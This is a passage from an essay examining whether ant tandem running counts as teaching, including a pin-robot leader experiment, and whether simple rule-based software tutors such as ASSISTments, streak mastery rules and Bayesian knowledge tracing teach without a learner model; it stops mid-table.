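Some psychologists hold that real teaching includes evaluating the pupil. In 2007, Richardson, Houston, Franks and others looked for such evaluation in rock ants by removing followers mid-run and timing how long the leaders waited. Leaders waited longer when the run had already lasted longer and when the goal was more valuable, which the researchers called evaluation.

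This is a kind of evaluation, but duration and value are facts about the journey rather than the follower. A leader could produce both results by setting her waiting time according to how long she had been walking and how good the food or nest was. Even if she gave up sooner on slow followers, she would only need to register the distance covered and the time taken. Followers use a similar rule when they lose a leader, searching longer if the food is further from the nest, and nobody takes this to mean that they are evaluating their teachers.

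Swapping the followers would be a better test. Halfway through a run, the experimenter would replace a follower that had kept up well with one that had never seen the route, and later remove the newcomer. A leader with a timer should wait as long for the newcomer as she would have for the original, whereas a leader with a learner model should treat them differently if she can tell them apart.

Leaders differ in how well they lead. Richardson, Coti and colleagues (2021), in *Leadership – not followership – determines performance in ant teams*, had 12 colonies of a related species move to a new nest five times. Before the last move, they removed prominent leaders from some colonies, prominent followers from others, both from a third set, and less prominent ants from the rest. Good leaders mattered more than good followers. The best leaders may be sensitive to their pupils, but they could equally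 know the route better or stop and start more promptly. Franklin and colleagues favour something like the last explanation for why pairs speed up during a run.

### Telling and teaching

Some biologists accepted everything in the 2006 study except the word "teaching", because the leader only passes on a location. We wouldn't normally say that someone who mentions where to find a good restaurant has taught us. These critics would reserve the word for passing on skills, concepts, rules and strategies, which the pupil can use again on new problems. By that definition, a cat teaches its kittens, but the ant only tells its follower where something is, as a honeybee does when its dance gives other bees the distance and direction of food.

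One reply is that much human teaching would then also count as telling. Schools spend many hours on dates and capital cities, and the critics concede that people call it teaching when a history teacher tells a pupil when a war took place.

The leading ant also isn't quite telling the follower where to go. A bee's dance contains the location, so another bee can attend the dance in the dark and then fly to the right place. The leading ant's scent only means "follow" and her standing still only means "I'm waiting", so the follower has to learn the route herself from what she passes. This is more like walking a new colleague to the canteen than giving directions. But the critics are right that the follower learns only one route, which is no use to her anywhere else.

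The case against the inseparability claim depends little on whether ants teach. Even if they don't, meerkats, which pass on a skill, are still a problem for the reading that covers all teaching. Ants were never evidence against the reading that covers only flexible teaching.

### What a follower takes away

In 2006, the evidence that followers learn the route was indirect. Followers looped about as if looking at landmarks, got home quickly and often became leaders. But an ant with some sense of direction might do all of this after learning only where the food was.

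In *Route learning during tandem running in the rock ant Temnothorax albipennis*, Sasaki, Danczak and colleagues (2020) marked individual ants and traced their paths as they followed a leader to food, went home and later set out again alone. On these later trips, the ants' paths resembled their own leader's route more than the routes of other tandem runs, which suggests that they had learned more than the food's location. Their paths home did not resemble the leader's route. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that followers memorise what they see on the way out, which helps less when they are facing the other way.

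*Social learning of navigational routes in tandem running acorn ants (Temnothorax nylanderi)* (Colomer-Vilaplana, Williams and colleagues, 2024) found that acorn ants also reuse the routes they have followed. When followers became leaders, they led their own pupils along the same route in 90% of runs. Ants that had followed slower runs needed less time on later trips. This suggests that a longer lesson teaches more, although the slow runs may have differed in other ways.

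A leader following a rule this simple teaches her pupil any detours in her route. In the experiment by Sasaki and colleagues, routes improved as individual ants gained experience, but not as one ant passed them to another. The leader can't tell that her pupil is learning a bad route, and she doesn't know a better one.

The most recent study, *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments* (Basari, Sendova-Franks and colleagues, 2025), examines the journey home. The researchers had colonies move to a nest 80 centimetres away, either with laboratory equipment and windows in view or with a white cloth hiding nearly everything. In each condition, they tracked 15 leaders and 17 followers going home alone, and 14 of the 17 followers looped. Nine of the 15 leaders looped when there were plenty of landmarks, but only one of 15 did when there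 were few.

Basari and colleagues interpret the loops as learning. They think that even ants who know a route well enough to teach it keep learning about it when there is more to learn. Every colony did the landmark-rich condition first, so practice might explain part of the difference, although at least six days passed between the two conditions, long enough for these ants to forget a move. Neither leaders nor followers retraced their outward path. Even the ant that came closest was on average more than 20 millimetres from it, over ten times the distance between the tips of her antennae. Together with the 2020 result, this suggests that a tandem run teaches the follower the way out, and that she has to find the way back using whatever else she has learned.

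### A pin in place of the teacher

If the leader's policy is as simple as it looks, a machine should be able to carry it out. Franks, Podesta and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic communication with ants*, built such a machine using an insect pin. They placed scent glands from a dead nest-mate on the pin's tip and mounted the pin on a motorised frame, which moved it about a millimetre above the floor. Neither the pin nor the glands touched the floor, so the machine should not have laid a trail.

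When an ant came out of the nest and started to follow, the pin led her along a straight or winding 30-centimetre course to an empty new nest. She explored the new nest in her own time. Once she came out, the researchers tracked her with a camera for up to half an hour to see whether she found her way home. For comparison, they carried other ants to the same spot with forceps, which gave those ants no chance to learn the way.

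| Group | How the ant got there | What else was different | Returned home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Followed the pin, straight path | Nothing | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Sinusoidal | Followed the pin, winding path | Nothing | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Cleaned | Followed the pin, straight path | Researchers washed the floor before she set off home | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Carried | Forceps | Nothing | 8 of 15 (53%) |
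| Control | Forceps | The pin had already run the course with no ant behind it | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Filmed | Forceps | Smaller arena, with a fixed camera overhead | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The filmed group was a check that the moving frame didn't push ants towards home. Its return rate isn't comparable because its arena was smaller, which makes home easier to find. Without that group, 38 of the 47 ants that followed the pin got home (81%), compared with 17 of the 30 that the researchers carried (57%). The odds of getting home were about three times as high for the ants that followed the pin. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few ants, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from barely above 1 to about 10. An analysis that also used the time each ant took gave a clearer result in the same direction.

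So following a pin helps, but it is less certain that it helps because the ant learns landmarks. In early trials, the researchers were surprised to see other ants walking exactly along the pin's path, as if there were a trail. They think the follower had laid one, perhaps because the pin, unlike a real leader, wasn't laying any. An ant could follow her own trail home without having learned any landmarks.

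Only the cleaned group rules this out, and its return rate (69%) is the closest to that of the carried ants (57%). In samples of this size, that gap could easily be chance. Franks and colleagues pooled the cleaned group with the other two because the three didn't differ significantly, but 16 ants are too few to show that washing the floor made no difference. Being held in forceps may also have upset the carried ants and made them wander. Comparing a larger cleaned group with ants handled in the same way would resolve most of these doubts.

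Sasaki and colleagues' results suggest another gap in the pin experiment: it tested the journey home, when followers make least use of the route they have been shown. A more informative test would let ants that had followed the winding course set out again alone. If they reproduced the bends, they must have learned the route from a pin.

### The hand on the joystick

The robot did only part of the leader's job, although the University of Bristol announced in *Robot helps reveal how ants pass on knowledge* that the robot had "taught the route successfully". The robot steered by itself, while a person watched the ant through a camera and controlled the speed with a joystick. The operator slowed the pin almost to a stop when the ant paused and moved it on when she caught up. A person also guided the start of each run by joystick and moved the pin by hand over the last centimetre.

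The leader responds to the pupil only by waiting, and in this experiment the waiting was done by a person, who has a theory of mind and knew why ants pause. For the experiment to show that a leader doesn't need a mind, a device would have to be able to do the waiting by detecting touch or distance.

There are good reasons to expect that it could. Real leaders and followers behave as if they were regulating the distance between them, and a leader keeps going when only a hair is touching her. The frame that moved the pin also tracked ants automatically on the journey home, so most of the equipment for measuring the gap was already there.

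The operator may not have contributed much either. The preset speed was 2 millimetres per second, and the average speed in the runs was 1.84 on the straight course and 1.92 on the winding one. On the straight course, the operator's adjustments added a net 13 seconds or so to a run that would otherwise have taken two and a half minutes. The runs may still have included some long waits offset by faster stretches, because the operator could speed the pin up as well as slow it down. Even so, much of the effect seems to have come from the slow preset speed.

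Distance might be a safer trigger than touch for a machine, at least if the machine is meant to lead other species too. *Restricted antennal movement impacts the tandem running dynamics in a ponerine ant* reports that, in colonies of a different kind of ant, ants whose antennae researchers had restricted took no longer than others to start a tandem run, though the colony's move as a whole took longer.

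Franks and colleagues did not run the experiment that would compare three pins: one controlled by a person, one that stops whenever the gap exceeds a few millimetres, and one that moves at a constant slow speed and never waits. If ants following the self-stopping pin got home as often as those following the person-controlled pin, the four-line policy would be enough to teach a route, and the teacher would be a machine whose instructions we can read in full. If ants following the constant-speed pin did equally well, even the waiting would be unnecessary, and tandem running, the best example for Franks's feedback criterion, would no longer support it.

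## Building a tutor from fixed rules

The leader of a tandem run has one decision to make, whether to walk or wait. A program that teaches school mathematics needs more rules than that. Its designer has to choose the order of the questions, the response to an answer, the help on offer, the point at which a pupil may leave a skill, and the time when the skill comes back. Each of these choices has a simple version that is easy to program, and together they make a tutor like this:

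- Ask the next question on the current skill.
- If the answer is right, say so and add one to the pupil's streak.
- If it is wrong, say so, show the message written for that wrong answer if there is one, and set the streak back to zero.
- If the pupil asks for a hint, show the next hint on the list.
- When the streak reaches three, move on to the next skill.
- Ask about the old skill again after one week and after two.

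Part of ASSISTments, a homework platform free to American schools, works in roughly this way, as Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016) describe in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*. The platform has practice sets for over 300 topics in middle-school mathematics, and the teacher chooses the topic and the length of the streak. Nothing in the list above refers to what the pupil knows, believes or wants.

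### The order of the questions

The simplest order is the same for every student. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner developed machines that showed a student one small item, or "frame", at a time. *Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) gives six frames that teach a child to spell "manufacture". The child copies the word, then the part that also appears in "factory", then the part that also appears in "manual". The child fills gaps in the next two frames and writes the whole word to complete a sentence in the last frame.

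Skinner wanted each step to be so small that a pupil could always take it. If he succeeded, a tutor would have little to adapt to, because quick and slow pupils would both answer correctly and differ only in speed. But writing the frames took a lot of work. He estimated that four years of spelling might need 20,000 to 25,000 of them, and the writers also had to try out each program and rewrite the frames that pupils often got wrong.

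According to EdTech Books' *Programmed Instruction*, Norman Crowder introduced the main alternative, the branching program, shortly afterwards. EBSCO's *Programmed Instruction* explains that each frame in a branching program has a multiple-choice question, and each option leads to a different frame. A right answer takes the pupil onward, while a wrong one takes the pupil back or through extra steps. Crowder did this without a computer, in a series of printed books called TutorText, according to Knowledge Jump's *Branching (Intrinsic Programming)*. The books adapted to their readers' answers without having a theory of mind.

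Early experiments found less benefit from branching than one might expect, given that it spares able pupils the steps they don't need and gives the others more explanation. In *Fixed sequence versus branching auto-instructional methods*, Silberman, Melaragno and colleagues (1961) used a computer to teach logic. One group got items that depended on their errors, and another got a fixed sequence. After adjusting for aptitude and training time, the researchers found no significant difference in test scores.

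That adjustment may hide some of the benefit, because branching can save time. In *Results of Initial Experiment in Automated Teaching*, Coulson and Silberman taught eight groups of ten junior college students using hand-simulated teaching machines. Branching saved time without changing scores, but with only 80 students, they could easily have missed a modest effect on scores. Smaller steps took longer and led to higher scores.

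Small steps did not always work best. In another experiment by Silberman and colleagues, with 17 people in each group, one group read the same material as ordinary paragraphs and chose what to look at. They did better on the test than the group that worked through the items in a fixed order.

### Feedback and hints

The usual rule for feedback is to tell students at once whether they are right. In the 1920s Sidney Pressey designed a multiple-choice machine that moved to the next question only when the student pressed the right key. Skinner preferred students to write their own answers, partly because he thought plausible wrong options would strengthen wrong responses. On one of his machines, the student wrote an answer on a paper strip, lifted a lever to uncover the correct one, and decided whether the two matched.

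Roschelle and colleagues review an ASSISTments experiment in which 63 pupils did their homework on a computer for two days. Those who got immediate feedback from the computer scored higher afterwards than those who got feedback from a teacher the next day. This advantage may hold mainly for practising procedures. Roschelle and colleagues also cite a large review which suggests that delayed feedback may be more useful when pupils have to understand a concept or apply it to something new.

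A designer also has to choose how much of the pupil's work to check. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Classroom Assistant*, du Boulay uses the equation 2(14 − x) = 23 + 3x, whose solution is x = 1. A pupil who multiplies the 14 by 2 but forgets to multiply the x gets 1.25. If a program checks only final answers, a prewritten message about brackets probably fits that answer, but an answer of 14 doesn't point to a particular mistake. A program that checks each line of working can respond to the mistake where it happens.

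In the research that du Boulay reviews, programs that checked only answers raised scores by an average of 0.31 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, and programs that checked each step raised them by 0.76. A gain of 0.2 would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking past about 8 in every 100 others. The two averages come from different sets of studies, 165 of programs that checked answers and 28 of programs that checked steps. In the only two studies that compared the methods directly, checking steps raised scores by an average of 0.40 more than checking answers. Programs that check steps often also keep a model of the pupil, so the finer checking may not explain all of the difference.

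Another weakness of prewritten messages is that many go to the pupils who need them least. Selent used ASSISTments data to work out the faulty procedures behind wrong answers and found that most errors came from a few procedures. These errors are the easiest to write messages for, but the pupils who gave the most common wrong answers often corrected themselves quickly without help.

Pupils who are stuck can ask ASSISTments for prewritten hints. They must judge for themselves when they need help, much as a follower ant decides when to stop and look around. Skinner's programs left less to the student, because the author decided in advance how quickly the help would fade. To teach a poem, the machine showed each line with a few letters missing, then with more missing, until after about 20 frames the student could write four lines unaided.

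### When a pupil may move on

A tutor's *mastery rule* determines when a pupil may move on from a skill. The usual rule in ASSISTments is three right answers in a row. A teacher can explain it to a class in one sentence, and its effects are easy to calculate.

Suppose a pupil has the same chance, p, of getting each question right. To get three in a row, the pupil first has to get two in a row and then answer one more question. With probability p that answer is right and the pupil is done. Otherwise the streak goes back to zero and the pupil starts again. If E₂ and E₃ are the average numbers of questions needed for two and three in a row, then:

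E₃ = E₂ + 1 + (1 − p)E₃, which gives E₃ = (E₂ + 1)/p

A single right answer takes 1/p questions on average. Working up from there:

E₃ = 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ = (1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p))

A pupil who is right nine times in ten needs about 3.7 questions, one who is right half the time needs 14, and one who guesses among four options needs 84. The rule therefore gives more practice to pupils who make more mistakes, without the tutor having to estimate anything.

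The next table shows the effect of changing the length of the streak. Each cell gives the average number of questions a pupil needs, followed by the chance of passing within 20 questions.

| Chance of a right answer | Two in a row | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 (over 99%) | 3.7 (over 99%) | 6.9 (99%) |
| 0.5 | 6 (98%) | 14 (79%) | 62 (25%) |
| 0.25 | 20 (64%) | 84 (20%) | 1,364 (1%) |

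If two correct answers in a row are enough to pass, most guessers pass within 20 questions. Requiring five stops nearly all of them, but pupils who already have the skill then have to answer almost twice as many questions as they would for three in a row. Of these pupils, 41% slip at least once and have to restart the streak, compared with 27% when three are required.

Requiring three correct answers in a row is a reasonable compromise against guessing, but it is weak against half-knowledge. A pupil who is right half the time has a 79% chance of passing within 20 questions, even without improving. Many real pupils will improve because they get feedback on every question, which the formula ignores by holding p, the chance of a correct answer, constant. But the tutor can't distinguish a pupil who understood at question 12 from one who had a lucky run there.

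Requiring pupils to type their answers helps almost as much as requiring a longer streak, and it doesn't add questions for pupils who know the material. If a typed guess is right one time in ten, a pupil who is guessing needs 1,110 questions on average to get three right in a row.

The streak counter stores information about a particular pupil. Nobody has shown that meerkats do this. One could call the counter a minimal learner model, but it records only recent answers. A pupil who slips on every third question has a count of zero after twelve questions, the same as a pupil who got all twelve wrong. The policy is still mind-blind because the count doesn't represent what the pupil knows. Other tutors estimate the pupil's knowledge, which they can do with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing.

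### When to ask again

Students forget, so a tutor needs some rule for review. Skinner's machine had frames arranged around a disk. When the student marked a frame as right, it dropped out, and the others came up again on the next turn until none were left. The student therefore got every frame right once, but could still forget it by the next month. Skinner dealt with that by repeating old terms and facts throughout later material.

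A better-known rule comes from the German journalist Sebastian Leitner, who in the 1970s popularised a flashcard box with several compartments. New cards start in the first compartment. A card moves one compartment along when the learner gets it right and returns to the first when the learner gets it wrong. The learner reviews the first compartment most often and the others at longer and longer intervals. If the intervals are one, two, four and eight days, a card the learner always gets right comes up four times in 15 days, while one the learner always gets wrong comes up every day. With only a cardboard box and these rules, each learner gets a timetable for each card that depends on their answers.

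ASSISTments can give pupils a question on a skill one week and two weeks after they pass it. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* that these checks also lead to further practice. Fixed dates are simpler than Leitner's boxes but fit the pupil less well, because a pupil who forgets a skill within three days gets the first check on the same day as one who would have remembered it for a year.

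### Whether pupils learn

This counts as teaching only if pupils learn more as a result. ASSISTments has unusually good evidence from a randomised trial in Maine, where the state gives every seventh-grade pupil a laptop to take home. Roschelle and colleagues assigned some schools to use ASSISTments and others to continue with their usual homework. Teachers spent a year getting used to the software before the researchers measured the next year's pupils. The analysis covered 2,850 pupils in 43 schools.

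At the end of the year, pupils in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on a standardised mathematics test, after using the software for an average of 14 hours. The gain was 0.29 for pupils whose earlier mathematics scores were at or below the median and 0.12 for the rest.

The pandemic interrupted a larger replication in North Carolina. Schools closed in March 2020, partway through the year the researchers had planned to measure, and the state cancelled its seventh-grade test. Feng, Huang and colleagues therefore compared the pupils a year later, when they were finishing eighth grade. Among 5,991 pupils in 63 schools, those from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 standard deviations higher. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* reports that 21.5% of the ASSISTments pupils were proficient, compared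 with 15.8% of the others.

The smaller effect isn't surprising after a shortened programme and a year's delay. There is also weak evidence that stronger pupils gained more, which is more puzzling because the reverse happened in Maine. Social Programs That Work puts the two effects at about 60% and 31% of a year's expected progress in mathematics, for less than $100 a pupil.

These gains can't be credited to the rules alone. Teachers also got training, coaching and reports showing which questions their pupils had missed and which wrong answers were common, to help them decide what to go over in class. As with the joystick in the ant experiment, the system included a person with a theory of mind. Murphy (2020) analysed the Maine trial further and found that teachers did direct their lessons at what pupils needed, but it was unclear how far this explained the gain. Some of the homework also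 came from ordinary textbooks, with no streak to complete, so both trials provide little evidence about the mastery rule in particular.

A smaller experiment is more useful for finding out whether the software teaches by itself, because it compares the same kind of homework with and without the computer's help. Roschelle and colleagues describe how 172 pupils all answered homework questions on a computer, but only some of them got feedback and guidance from it. Those pupils scored higher afterwards. The experiment lasted less than a week, so it can't show that the benefit persists.

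### Simple software and careful designers

Researchers had spent decades on tutoring systems that could hold a conversation, respond to a pupil's boredom or improve their own teaching, but the tutors with tens or hundreds of thousands of users had few of these abilities. Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, suggests that tutors may not need them. A simple program can work well if intelligent people design it and intelligent teachers use its reports. The developers of ASSISTments, for example, ran hundreds of quick randomised experiments on questions such as whether hints work better as text or as video. Baker also allows that the abilities may be missing because research takes a long time to reach classrooms.

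His description of what pupils use is now partly out of date. Tutors that could talk with pupils were then mostly research projects, but anyone with a phone can now ask a language model to explain fractions, so simple tutors may no longer be the most widely used. Schools still use dedicated platforms, though. Darling-Aduana and Capers (2026), in *Evaluating a Personalized Online Learning Tool for Academic Recovery*, found that pupils in one district in the south-eastern United States did better on mathematics and reading tests when using a platform called i-Ready.

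We can't tell from that result how simple software compares with a language model. A fair comparison would give two groups the same questions for the same amount of time, one with prewritten hints and the other with a language model to talk to, and then test both groups without any help. Even if the language model group scored much higher, Baker's other point, that well-designed simple software can teach, would still hold, and that point is enough to make the case against the all-teaching reading.

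### How the rules go wrong

Pupils learn the tutor's rules along with the mathematics. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*) observed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 using a program that taught them to draw scatterplots. Some pupils asked for hint after hint until the program gave them the answer. Others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepted a number. The researchers called both behaviors "gaming the system" and saw 24% of the pupils do it at least once.

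Pupils spent only 3% of the observed time gaming, compared with 11% chatting off-topic, but gaming was more closely associated with poor results. The correlation between gaming and the final test score was −0.38, or −0.34 after adjusting for pupils' prior knowledge and general achievement.

Pupils who game the tutor may be the ones who were already struggling. To check this, Baker and colleagues compared the eight heaviest gamers with 24 pupils who had also started with very low scores but never gamed. The gamers averaged 44% on the final test and the others 68%. With only eight gamers, a gap this large could still be due to chance (p = 0.10). The gamers may also have been quicker to give up in general.

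The scatterplot program kept a running estimate of each pupil's skills, so it didn't rely purely on fixed rules, but the pupils exploited its fixed responses to wrong answers and requests for help. Making answers harder to guess only partly prevents this. LearnLab's *Path choice* points out that a pupil determined to avoid learning can make mistakes on purpose, since each mistake brings another hint.

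A designer can add rules against this. If only first attempts count towards the streak and asking for a hint resets it to zero, a pupil can no longer get out of the exercise by clicking through the hints. But a pupil who needs a hint also loses the streak by asking for one, and may guess instead.

A streak also doesn't record why a pupil made an error. Suppose two pupils each get two questions right and then attempt du Boulay's equation. One answers 1.25 because she believes that the number outside a bracket multiplies only the first term inside it. The other handles the bracket correctly but works out 28 − 23 as 6, and answers 1.2. Both streaks go back to zero, and both pupils get more questions of the same kind. The second pupil has little to learn from these, while the first needs an explanation of how brackets work. Unless the designer foresaw her answer and wrote a message for it, she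 may go on practising her mistake.

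## Measuring what a knowledge estimate adds to a software tutor

A software tutor can model its pupils by estimating what each one knows. A designer who wants a tutor without such a model needs to know what pupils would lose.

A fair test of a knowledge estimate keeps the lessons, questions and hints the same and changes only the rule that acts on the pupil's answers. Du Boulay's averages compare finished products, so they can't show which feature helped.

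### How the estimate works

The best-known method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed for a tutor that taught programming. It assumes that a pupil either has a skill or lacks it, and it keeps one number per skill, the probability that the pupil has it. *Time-dependant Bayesian knowledge tracing* sets out the standard version, which needs four values for each skill:

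- L, the probability that the pupil has the skill, which needs a starting value
- S, the chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a pupil who has the skill
- G, the chance of a lucky guess by a pupil who lacks it
- T, the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill learns it from one question

After each answer, the tutor first works out K, the probability that the pupil had the skill when answering:

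Right answer: K = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

Wrong answer: K = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G))

It then allows for the chance that the pupil has just learned the skill, which gives the new value of L:

New L = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose L starts at 0.40, with S = 0.10, G = 0.20 and T = 0.15. If the first answer is right, the pupil either had the skill and didn't slip (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or lacked it and guessed (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). So K = 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and the new L = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79. A second right answer raises L to 0.95 and a third to 0.99.

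Tutors usually let a pupil move on when the knowledge estimate reaches 0.95. The estimate is 0.952 after two right answers, so for a pupil who makes no mistakes, this procedure is the same as requiring two right answers in a row.

The two rules part when there is a mistake. Here are two pupils who each get one of their first four questions wrong:

| Question | First pupil | Estimate afterwards | Second pupil | Estimate afterwards |
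|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 0.22 | Right | 0.79 |
| 2 | Right | 0.62 | Wrong | 0.42 |
| 3 | Right | 0.90 | Right | 0.80 |
| 4 | Right | 0.98 | Right | 0.96 |

The first pupil passes after question 3 under a two-in-a-row rule, but after question 4 under the estimate, because the early mistake still counts. The second pupil passes after question 4 under both. Under a three-in-a-row rule, the first pupil would pass after question 4 and the second after question 5.

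With these parameters, the rules can never differ by much. The formulas imply that a pupil passes on the second or third right answer in a row, whatever came before. Two are enough if the estimate was at least 0.39 when the run began; otherwise the pupil needs three. The tutor's record of earlier answers therefore affects only whether it asks one more question after two right answers in a row.

The rules can even be identical if S is set to zero and L starts at 0.15, with G and T unchanged. A wrong answer then means that the pupil lacked the skill, so K falls to zero and the new L is 0.15, however well the pupil had been doing. Three right answers in a row then raise L to 0.55, 0.88 and 0.98. This is the three-in-a-row rule with a probability in place of a count. A researcher who could only watch the tutor at work, as with the meerkats, could not tell whether it had a learner model.

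*Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* notes that the method usually assumes pupils never forget a skill once they have it. No choice of parameters changes this, so a tutor that uses the method still needs a separate rule for review.

### Deciding when a pupil may move on

Early evidence for using a knowledge estimate came from Corbett and Anderson's programming tutor. Students scored higher on a test when the tutor used its estimates to set extra exercises than when it set none. But the extra exercises might have helped no matter how they were chosen.

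*Defining Mastery* (Kelly, Wang and colleagues, 2015) made the more useful comparison, using data from ASSISTments. Of 287 pupils who got their first three questions on a skill right, 258 (90%) also got the next one right. A knowledge estimate with a threshold of 0.95 would have held back 32 of the 287, but 27 of those 32 got the next question right.

The estimate therefore hardly separated pupils who were ready from those who weren't. Of the pupils it would have passed, 91% got the next answer right, compared with 84% of those it would have held back. All 287 pupils had the same record on the skill, so their estimates presumably differed only because rates of guessing and slipping vary between skills.

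Getting one more question of the same kind right is an easy test, so Kelly and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment that ended with a transfer question, which asked pupils to apply the skill in a new way. One group practised until they had three correct answers in a row, and the other until they had five. The researchers then applied the knowledge estimate to both groups' answers.

| Rule | Pupils who met it | Of these, right on the transfer question |
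|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 33 of 37 | 17 (52%) |
| Five in a row | 23 of 37 | 16 (70%) |
| Estimate of at least 0.95 | 60 of 74 | 31 (52%) |

Kelly and colleagues concluded that both streak rules were more accurate than the estimate. For three in a row, the difference is too small to be meaningful. Five in a row looks better, but mainly because it identified more of the pupils who couldn't transfer the skill. It did little to help them. Counting pupils who never satisfied the rule, 19 of the 37 in the five-in-a-row group got the transfer question right, compared with 17 of 37 in the other group.

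*Experimental Analysis of Mastery Learning Criteria* (Pelánek and Řihák, 2017) compared rules more systematically, using real data and simulated pupils. It found that the choice of modelling technique mattered less than which data the rule used and where its threshold was set. In the simulations, a well-chosen streak length often did almost as well as the best possible use of Bayesian knowledge tracing, even when the simulated pupils learned exactly as that method assumes.

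Streak rules do worse when pupils who know the material often slip. Pelánek's *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, which again uses simulated learners, explains that a streak rule then discards too much information, because one wrong answer resets the count. Fixing this does not require an estimate of knowledge. Pelánek also tried a running average of right and wrong answers that gives recent answers more weight. With suitable settings, its decisions often correlated above 0.9 with those of the model that had generated the simulated learners.

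ALEKS, a commercial learning platform, has used a points rule, which is another way to relax the streak requirement. A right answer earns one point, or two if the previous answer was also right. A wrong answer takes away one point, and the pupil passes at five. Three right answers in a row are still enough, but a pupil who answers right, right, wrong, right, right also passes on the fifth question, whereas the three-in-a-row rule would require a sixth.

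Knowledge tracing can also do harm if its assumptions are wrong. Pelánek simulated learners whose knowledge grew in several steps, whereas the method assumes a single jump from not knowing to knowing. With the usual threshold of 0.95, it passed nearly all of them too early. Its parameter estimates were also unreliable. The estimated chance of a slip was 31% with 15 answers from each learner and 7% with 50, although the same process produced the answers. A designer who reads 0.95 as 95% certainty that a pupil has mastered the skill may be badly mistaken.

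*Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* listed both streaks and knowledge estimates among the rules still in use in 2025. For deciding when a pupil may move on, however, switching from a well-set streak to a knowledge estimate is unlikely to help pupils learn much more.

### Correcting the pupil's own error

A learner model might be more useful if it recorded what a pupil gets wrong as well as how likely the pupil is to be right. In the 1980s, many researchers thought this would enable computer tutors to match human ones. They built long catalogues of faulty procedures so that a program could identify which one a pupil was following.

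Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989), in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, tested the assumption that pupils learn more when teaching targets their specific errors. Some pupils got this kind of teaching, while others were shown the correct procedure again. Both groups did better than pupils who got no teaching, but correcting specific errors was not clearly better than reteaching the procedure.

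Many errors don't come from a firm false belief, which makes this result less surprising. If a pupil makes one mistake on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, an explanation of Monday's mistake is wasted. Selent later found that pupils who gave the most common wrong answers often corrected themselves, which fits this account. Reteaching also covers the point the pupil got wrong, along with some the pupil already knew, so its main drawback may be the extra time it takes.

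The following year, John Self published *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*. In it he advised designers not to diagnose problems that their tutor cannot treat. If a program has only one explanation of brackets, there is no point in working out which of four misunderstandings a pupil has. He also advised designers to have pupils give the system the information it needs, so that it doesn't have to guess. A hint button does this in a small way.

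*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports a comparison similar to Sleeman's, but with simulated pupils. One language model tutored another, which played pupils with gaps in their knowledge, false beliefs or both. One of the tutors tested always explained the relevant rule, which is close to reteaching. Another always contrasted the pupil's faulty reasoning with correct reasoning. After up to five turns of tutoring, the first tutor's pupils had solved 49% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23% for the second tutor's pupils. On simpler arithmetic problems, the figures were 31% and 19%. Addressing the error did better only on multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, by 54% to 50%.

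A third tutor, which always worked through a similar problem, did far better than the other two on both sets of mathematics problems (66% and 80%). A language model may be unusually good at copying a worked solution, so these figures are a poor guide to how children would do. They do show that knowing about an error helps little if the tutor gives the wrong kind of response.

### Choosing what the pupil does next

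Self's advice suggests that a knowledge estimate should be most valuable when a tutor has many ways to act on it. A tutor that follows a mastery rule can only ask another question or stop, while others can choose among dozens of words or several kinds of exercise. The best results for learner models come from these wider choices.

In Richard Atkinson's classic 1972 experiment, students learned German vocabulary. For one group, a computer estimated whether each word was unlearned, held only briefly in memory, or learned for good by each student, and used these estimates to choose the next word. A week later, these students remembered 79% of the words, compared with 58% for students who chose words themselves and 38% for students who saw them in random order.

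That is a large effect, but tracking each student's answers was not enough to produce it. In a fourth group, the computer also tracked the answers but treated all the words as equally hard. These students remembered 54%, slightly less than those who had chosen for themselves. The rise to 79% came from adding information about how hard each word was.

Random order is also a weak baseline. A flashcard box like Leitner's would have avoided much of the same waste without estimating what the student knew. Atkinson's experiment didn't include one, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain depended on having a model.

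Researchers have since tried many ways for a computer to learn a teaching policy, often by rewarding it for choices that lead to better results. In 2019 Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed the experiments that compared such policies with simpler ways of ordering material. In over half of them, the learned policy did significantly better. Learned policies succeeded most often when researchers had built in ideas from the psychology of learning, as Atkinson had done with memory. A policy that relied heavily on one model of the student was riskier, because the model might be wrong.

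Two trials from 2026 studied this with real students. The first, *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), involved 113 undergraduates learning to write logic proofs. Between ordinary problems, the tutor could give them two kinds of example. A guided example contained all the statements of a proof, and the student had to supply the missing reasons. A buggy example contained errors to find and fix.

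One version of the tutor used Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate how well a student knew each rule of logic. It compared each estimate with the average for 721 earlier students, giving double weight to the rules needed in the current problem. Students who were ahead overall got buggy examples, and the rest got guided ones. A second version used a policy learned by a neural network from earlier students' data. For the control group, the tutor chose at random. The test score, out of 100, combined accuracy, speed and the shortness of the proof.

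| How the tutor chose | Students | Buggy examples | Guided examples | Mean test score |
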